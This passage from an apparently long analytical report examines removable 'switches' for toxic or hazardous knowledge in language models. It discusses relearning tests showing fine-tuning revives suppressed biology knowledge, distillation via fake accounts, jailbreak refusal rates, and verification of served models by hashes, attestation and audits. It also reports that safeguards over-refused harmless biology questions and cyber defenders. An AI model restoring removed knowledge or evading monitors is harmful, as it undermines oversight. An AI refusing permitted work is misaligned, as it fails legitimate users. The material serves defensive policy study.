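| RMU, before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU, after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| REX, before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

RMU's large rebound on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 is strong evidence of suppression. The fine-tuning data contained little biology, and the same training changed the original models' scores by about 1 point at most, so the models can't simply have become better at answering tests.

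The paper's main result for REX, a rise from 32.4% to 42.8%, depends on when the developer deletes the new experts. Jin and colleagues put the experts back, fine-tuned the full model, and then deleted them again. During fine-tuning, the experts absorb much of what the model relearns about biology. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the last row better indicates what would happen if they fine-tuned it.

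The share of the original reduction that survives fine-tuning makes the versions easier to compare. If W is the score of the original model, W₀ the score after removal and W₁ the score after fine-tuning, then

share kept = (W − W₁) / (W − W₀).

REX kept 53% to 83% when the developer deleted the experts last and 35% to 51% when the developer deleted them first, while RMU kept 3% to 36%. REX is therefore more durable in either order, but a downloaded model could regain half or more of the lost biology score without anyone trying to restore it. REX's advantage was smaller in cybersecurity, where REX with the experts deleted first and RMU both ended at 35.7% on Gemma 4.

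A tester also needs to know that deletion worked because of what the deleted experts had learned, not because removing any part of a network does damage. Jin and colleagues checked this by deleting five random selections of experts, which barely lowered the biology score. General knowledge was 82.4% after these random deletions, almost the same as the 82.3% after deleting the new experts.

The comparison with random experts rules out general damage as the main explanation, but it is a weak control. After REX, the new experts carried 65% to 76% of the router's weight on biology text across the three models, so deleting them removes the most heavily used experts for that subject. A stronger control would delete the original experts that process the most biology. For toxic text, the tester should also compare against deleting the experts that process the most informal conversation, to check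 that the switch removes abuse and not just a casual style.

Relearning may be less informative for abuse than for biology, because even a model that never saw the toxic dataset could learn to write insults from a few hundred examples. If that reference model learns almost immediately, a public model that learns slightly faster will look much the same. Specialised slurs, the habits of particular forums and politely worded contempt would probably take longer to learn, so a difference between the models would be easier to detect.

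### Checking which version the operator serves

Passing these tests doesn't help the public if the operator serves a different version of the model. In the experiments on FlexOlmo, SGTM, GRAM and REX, the researchers switched the content off themselves. Chatbot users see only the answers, which may not reveal what is on the server. In two comparisons, Jin and colleagues found that blocking the router from using the new experts gave nearly the same scores as deleting them. An operator could therefore leave a toxic module loaded, block it, and unblock it later.

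The switch may also have intermediate settings. Roland and colleagues found that gradually raising a GRAM module's weight from 0 to 1 restores its ability up to the level of a model trained on all the data. Anyone checking the served version has to check these settings as well as the model's weights.

Four methods could help, and they require trust in different people or equipment:

| Method | What it can establish | What the user must trust |
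|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Whoever tested the original file |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded certain software and weights | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proof | An answer came from weights that the operator had committed to | The proof system and its software |
| Third-party audit | The auditor's findings about the model, data and servers | The auditor, and the operator between visits |

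A secure hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint is impractical. A developer could publish the public model's hash before training a toxic module. Anyone who later downloads the public weights could then confirm that they haven't changed since before that training. Post-training or converting the weights to a smaller number format would change the hash, so the developer would have to publish a new one and explain the change. For a chatbot on a website, a hash alone doesn't show which model is running, because the operator could publish the hash of one file and run another.

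Hardware attestation helps users check that they are reaching the tested version of the model. A suitable processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If that software also hashes the weights and settings, the signed statement can cover them too. The user's device checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of the tested version, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. Without that connection, the operator could use one machine to pass the check and another to answer the user. The method fails if someone breaks the chip's protection or if the measurements leave out a setting that can turn the toxic module on.

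A cryptographic proof avoids the need to trust the chip. The operator publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the operator can then prove that the committed model computed it from the user's prompt. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so an operator of a large model might prove only a random sample of answers.

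Sampling can still catch frequent cheating. If the operator uses the wrong version for a fraction q of its answers and an auditor checks k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one of those is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 1%, checking 300 answers gives a 95% chance. The operator must commit to a record of every answer before learning which ones the auditor will check, because otherwise it could use the right version only for those.

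Attestation and proofs establish which model ran, but not whether that model still contains what it learned from toxic text. An operator could prove that every answer came from a particular model even if abusive content were spread throughout that model's shared parameters. Someone still has to examine the weights, the labels on the training data and the results of relearning tests. An outside auditor could do this without the operator publishing the weights, and could record the hash of the model that passed.

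The auditor could then spot-check the chatbot by sending it harmless prompts and comparing its token probabilities with those of the approved copy. A FlexOlmo model with its toxic module on would usually give different probabilities even for harmless text, because the module takes part of the weight that would otherwise go to the public expert. Different hardware also changes the probabilities slightly, so the auditor would have to allow for that. The prompts should come from ordinary accounts, since an operator that recognised the auditor could send only the auditor's prompts to the approved version.

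An audit with occasional spot checks is probably enough for a chatbot whose only restricted content is toxic text. Users can spot and report abusive text, but this is much harder for them to do with private addresses from the training data or dangerous laboratory techniques. Attestation is easier to justify when the same switch also controls private or dangerous information like this.

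## Deciding who may use the version with the content on

A developer who has built a working switch still has to decide who may use the model with the toxic content on. Shi and colleagues would turn the content on in a research setting and off for a general audience, which leaves open who counts as a researcher and who verifies it.

### The argument for two versions

The case for offering two versions has four premises:

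1. The toxic text helps people do legitimate research or moderation.
2. General access to a model trained on it causes harm.
3. The operator can identify the legitimate users.
4. The public version stays off.

The developer could leave the toxic text out if it helped nobody, or give everyone the full model if general access did no harm. The switch adds work without keeping the toxic text from the public if the operator can't tell researchers from harassers, or if users can turn the content back on in the public version.

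There is fairly good evidence that toxic training text helps a model recognise abuse, but that doesn't mean anyone needs a second version. If moderators only need labels, one model trained with the SLUNG method of Wang and colleagues could serve both them and the public. The main reason for a switch is therefore to serve researchers who need a model that writes abuse, a much smaller group than everyone who works on toxicity. Leaving the text out may also make the public version less capable. Li and colleagues found that a moderate amount of 4chan text could improve a model's score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge.

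The harm from general access is easy to overstate, because people can insult strangers without a language model, and anyone who wants a model's help can download one that will give it. The ethics statement in *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced the open models used in several toxicity experiments, similarly defends a permissive licence on the grounds that comparable models were already available, so a stricter licence would not have removed the overall risk. This argument is strong for a determined harasser but much weaker for a child using a homework chatbot, who isn't looking for another model and would see abuse only because this one wrote it. If abusive models are easy to find, researchers can use them too, which also weakens the case for the switch.

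An operator can't easily tell a researcher from a harasser by the request alone. Both might ask for 500 insults aimed at one group, and either could claim to be building a classifier. The operator has to check who the person is and what they do with the output, which takes time and tends to favour people at large institutions. The operator can tolerate some mistakes with toxic text, though, because a harasser who gets access receives insults, which are bad for the targets but far less dangerous than instructions for a weapon. The operator can also cap how much each account generates, review the logs and close any accounts that are misused.

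The toxic content might not stay off in the public version, because fine-tuning can revive suppressed content and GRAM's shared parameters can keep traces of restricted text. A developer can avoid both problems by serving a model that never trained on the toxic dataset, such as the public model underneath a basic FlexOlmo. The developer can then promise only that the toxic dataset adds nothing to whatever abusive language the model learned from ordinary web text. Users of a hosted chatbot also need some assurance, such as an outside audit, that they are getting this version.

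### A worked trade-off

Each premise can be partly true, so it helps to see how much of each the argument needs. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Let R be the value of the research under open access and H the expected harm from misuse. Vetting preserves a share v of the research value, lets through a share g of the harm, and costs c to run. The value of the switch is then

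V = v · R − g · H − c.

With R = 100, H = 150, v = 0.8, g = 0.1 and c = 20, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Research value | Harm | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100 | 150 | 0 | −50 |
| No access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch with vetting | 80 | 15 | 20 | 45 |

The switch does best here, but an operator can make it worse than no access by vetting too loosely or too strictly. This happens if more than 40% of the harm gets through, because 0.4 × 150 equals the remaining value of 60, or if vetting preserves less than 35% of the research value.

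With the other numbers fixed, the switch is the best policy only when the harm, H, is between about 44 and 600. Below 44, open access is better because the burden of vetting outweighs the harm it prevents. Above 600, even a tenth of the harm outweighs the value of the research. The harm from toxic text could plausibly be below 44 if H counts only the harm that people couldn't already do with other models. The harm from instructions for a biological weapon might be above 600.

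R should likewise count only the benefit researchers can't get with less effort or risk. Suppose a small model fine-tuned on toxic comments would give them 60 of the 100 at negligible risk. The switch would then add 0.8 × 40 − 15 − 20 = −3, so it wouldn't be worth building. This is a serious possibility for toxicity research, because small generators of abuse already exist and nobody has shown how much more a large one would contribute.

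A single total also hides who gains and who loses. A platform may get most of the benefit from better moderation, while the targets of the abuse bear most of the harm that gets through. An operator who sets the numbers without consulting those targets is likely to underestimate H.

### Hosted access and open weights

With hosted access, the provider runs the model on its own servers and controls the switch. Users send text and receive answers. The provider can turn the toxic text on for one user's account, record what that user does with it, and turn it off again the same day.

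Roland and colleagues connect this kind of control to least privilege, an established security principle under which each user gets only the permissions a task requires. A moderator who needs labels could get a toxicity score and a short explanation from the full model, but no freely written text. This would let many more people benefit from the toxic training data without giving them a generator. One risk is that a harasser could keep rewording an insult until its score dropped and then post it.

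Removable modules also make a rarely used version cheaper to host. When Roland and colleagues tested five profiles, separate filtered models needed five times as many parameters in total as one ordinary model, no matter how few people used each one, while GRAM added only its small modules. But they acknowledge that using GRAM in a commercial system would take significant effort, and they don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

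Users with hosted access can still copy the model's output. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers, often through thousands of fake accounts, and uses them to train another model that may have no safeguards. Training a small abusive model might take far less output. The expert and anti-expert in DExperts worked well after fine-tuning on about 650 comments each, so one approved account could probably generate enough insults, and a cap on output would hardly prevent it. But the same person could use public comments instead, so the extra harm may be small.

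Hosted access also depends on nobody stealing the weights. OpenAI lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in cybersecurity at launch.

If a developer publishes a model's weights with the toxic module included, it can't control who uses that module. Jin and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can remove the model's external safeguards, so the developer must delete the module before release, not merely block it. They designed REX so that the releasing party keeps the removable experts, serves the full model to authorised users and publishes only the version without those experts. Authorised users also get slightly weaker performance, since the full REX models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than the original models on the hazardous-knowledge tests after identical fine-tuning.

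If the developer sends the module to vetted researchers and one of them shares it, nobody can recall it. A small module is easier to share, and a rank-16 module of the kind Pirchert and colleagues made would take up only about 46 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The invented numbers above give a sense of how quickly the risk grows. After a leak, everyone has access, so the research value rises to 100 and the harm to 150. With running costs of 20, the total is −70 instead of 45. If the chance of a leak is q, the expected value is

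45 · (1 − q) − 70 · q = 45 − 115q,

which is positive only while q is below about 39%. If each laboratory with a copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among n laboratories is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. With 25 laboratories it is already just under 40%.

Deleting the toxic module before release protects ordinary users of the published model, but a skilled person who wants an abusive version can build a replacement, even if the original is kept perfectly secret. FlexOlmo lets any data owner, including someone with an archive of 4chan posts, train a compatible module on top of the public model.

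The researchers with the best case for toxic pretraining data need more than an ordinary hosted chatbot. To study how a model's concept of toxicity develops, they need to read its activations, compare versions from different stages of training and fine-tune it. A provider could let them run these experiments on its machines and take away measurements but not weights. That would cost more than a chatbot account, but each laboratory would not need its own copy of the model.

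### How AI companies restrict their most capable models

AI companies already offer different versions of one model to different users. The examples are in cybersecurity and biology, where a single successful misuse could do great damage. These versions differ mainly in their safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes removing training content from the public version.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards pass some requests to one of Anthropic's Opus models. These include requests for help with research and development in the life sciences, and with tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic offers it through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.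 Scientists in the life sciences programme get safeguards suited to professional biology, and all other safeguards stay in place. At launch, only a set of US organisations had access, and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend it to others. Anthropic had used the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI restricts the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reports that the model meets the "Critical" threshold of its safety framework, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the broadly released version reviews and repairs code but refuses requests such as those for a working demonstration of an exploit. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the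 advanced abilities first, then extend access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

Daybreak has two levels of approval, Blue and Red, and OpenAI's help page describes the benefit as "reduced refusals". Blue approval alone doesn't reduce refusals for Astra; the user's organisation must also have Red approval, which individuals can't apply for. Even then, an administrator must enable the reduced refusals and the user must turn them on for a request. OpenAI also has separate models for cybersecurity, one of which needs its own approval. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company's list of controls: identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

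Because the public Astra still has its advanced abilities, OpenAI has to prevent people from tricking it into using them. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards check the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, so some of the remaining 8.5% may still be blocked. Even so, those missed refusals show why a developer might prefer to remove the content from the public version altogether.

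The companies' restrictions have also hindered legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic says its newest biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than those it launched with Fable 5, which suggests the earlier ones interrupted many of them. A removable toxic module would avoid this problem because it doesn't require screening each request. But without the module, the public version might misread a victim's account of abuse, and that would be harder to notice than a refusal.

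### Vetting researchers under EU law

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves whom to approve. This lets a provider turn away researchers whose findings might embarrass it, such as a team measuring how often its chatbot insults people. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the decision to a public authority instead.

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. It covers platform data and doesn't oblige anyone to share a language model, so it is relevant here only as a working example of vetting. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, access previously depended on platforms' voluntary initiatives. Now each EU country has an independent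 authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator, that assesses applications and acts as the intermediary with the platform.

The procedure has five main steps:

1. The researcher considers whether publicly accessible data would be enough.
2. If not, the researcher applies through a central EU portal, either to the coordinator in the platform's home country or to one in their own country, which forwards the application.
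3. The coordinator checks the applicant and the request. It has 80 working days, or about four months.
4. If it approves the request, the coordinator decides how the platform must provide the data.
5. The coordinator continues to oversee the researcher and, as Mondaq notes of the Irish regulator, can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

Applicants for data access must belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties, according to *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, adds that applicants must disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, and that they get only the access that is necessary and proportionate.

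The first applicants found the procedure slow and demanding. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The application was refused on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that they were vetted researchers or could keep the data secure, and had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot project for this kind of data access, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result.

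*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports, citing a European Commission official, that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had yet obtained access. The procedure was only about seven months old, and the official said it was improving, so these early results may not be typical. In the worked example, a vetting procedure that approves nobody has a v of 0, so the switch would bring a loss of 20 and no benefit. The early results suggest that an operator should test its application process with real researchers before relying on it.

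A provider of a toxic module could adopt the independent decision, the published criteria and the power to end access without copying the whole procedure. Under the EU delegated regulation that sets out the procedure, available on EUR-Lex, platforms should also publish catalogues of their data and suggest ways of providing access. The provider could publish a similar catalogue of modules, describing the text each was trained on, so that researchers know what they can request.

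Four months is a long wait for a moderation team facing a new slur. A mistaken approval does less damage with toxic text than with exploits or pathogens, so a provider could reasonably let established teams get labels from the model immediately and keep the slower review for people who want to generate abuse or work with the weights.

### Who gets left out

Moderators are the most obvious users of a toxicity classifier, but many would fail the Article 40 conditions. A platform's own moderation team has commercial ties, as does a company that moderates forums for paying clients. Volunteer moderators usually don't belong to a scientific institution. The conditions suit independent research into platforms but would be a poor way to decide who may use a moderation tool.

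The companies' programmes exclude different users. An independent researcher can't apply for Daybreak Red, and a hospital outside the United States couldn't use Mythos 5.1 at launch. OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak users extend their access to customers, though it has a separate partner programme for outside services. If a provider applied the same rule to a toxic module, a small moderation company could use the module for its own forum but not for a client's.

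Applicants can also be refused access, or lose it, because of an error. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff couldn't override the result. It had also removed access from some individual users after finding a fault in its verification process, and it didn't guarantee they would get it back.

Vetting may exclude the people who would contribute most to work on toxic text. Community groups that monitor harassment, speakers of minority dialects and people who have been targets of abuse often know which words have become threats and which their own community has reclaimed. Few of them have a university post or a company's legal department. A provider could let an approved institution sponsor them, pay them to test the classifier, and let them appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. Each of these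 measures raises the running cost c but may raise v by more.

### The people who read the abuse

The toxic text can also harm approved users. Some of them have to read it to label it, check a classifier's mistakes and judge whether generated examples are realistic. Hours of this can be distressing, especially for people in the groups the text attacks.

The reading adds up quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team generates 10,000 abusive examples and has three people label each one, at 15 seconds per label. Together, the three would spend 125 hours reading insults and threats generated for the project. The operator should count this exposure against the project even if every approved user is honest and no example leaves the laboratory.

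A better classifier could reduce exposure elsewhere, because moderators wouldn't have to read posts it could remove reliably. The switch's effect on total exposure depends on how much new abusive text researchers generate and how many posts the classifier then handles without a person. Neither figure is available for a toxic module.

Researchers can reduce how much toxic text people have to read by labelling only a sample, or by using an existing classifier for the obvious cases. People still have to label the disputed posts, such as sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and dialect that outsiders mistake for abuse. The judgement of the affected groups matters most for these posts, so the burden falls on the people most likely to find the text painful. A team could ask them to help write the labelling rules and review a limited number of hard cases, instead of working through thousands of examples. It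 should also warn annotators before they see the text, limit their hours, pay for support, and let them stop without losing pay.

The moderators' version could become a source of abuse. A moderator who asks for a summary of a hostile thread might get a new insult if the model continues the thread's style. OpenAI's practice of keeping normal refusals in place until an approved user chooses to reduce them would work well here. The moderators' version could use what it learned from toxic text to label and explain posts, and write abuse only when someone with permission asks for it.
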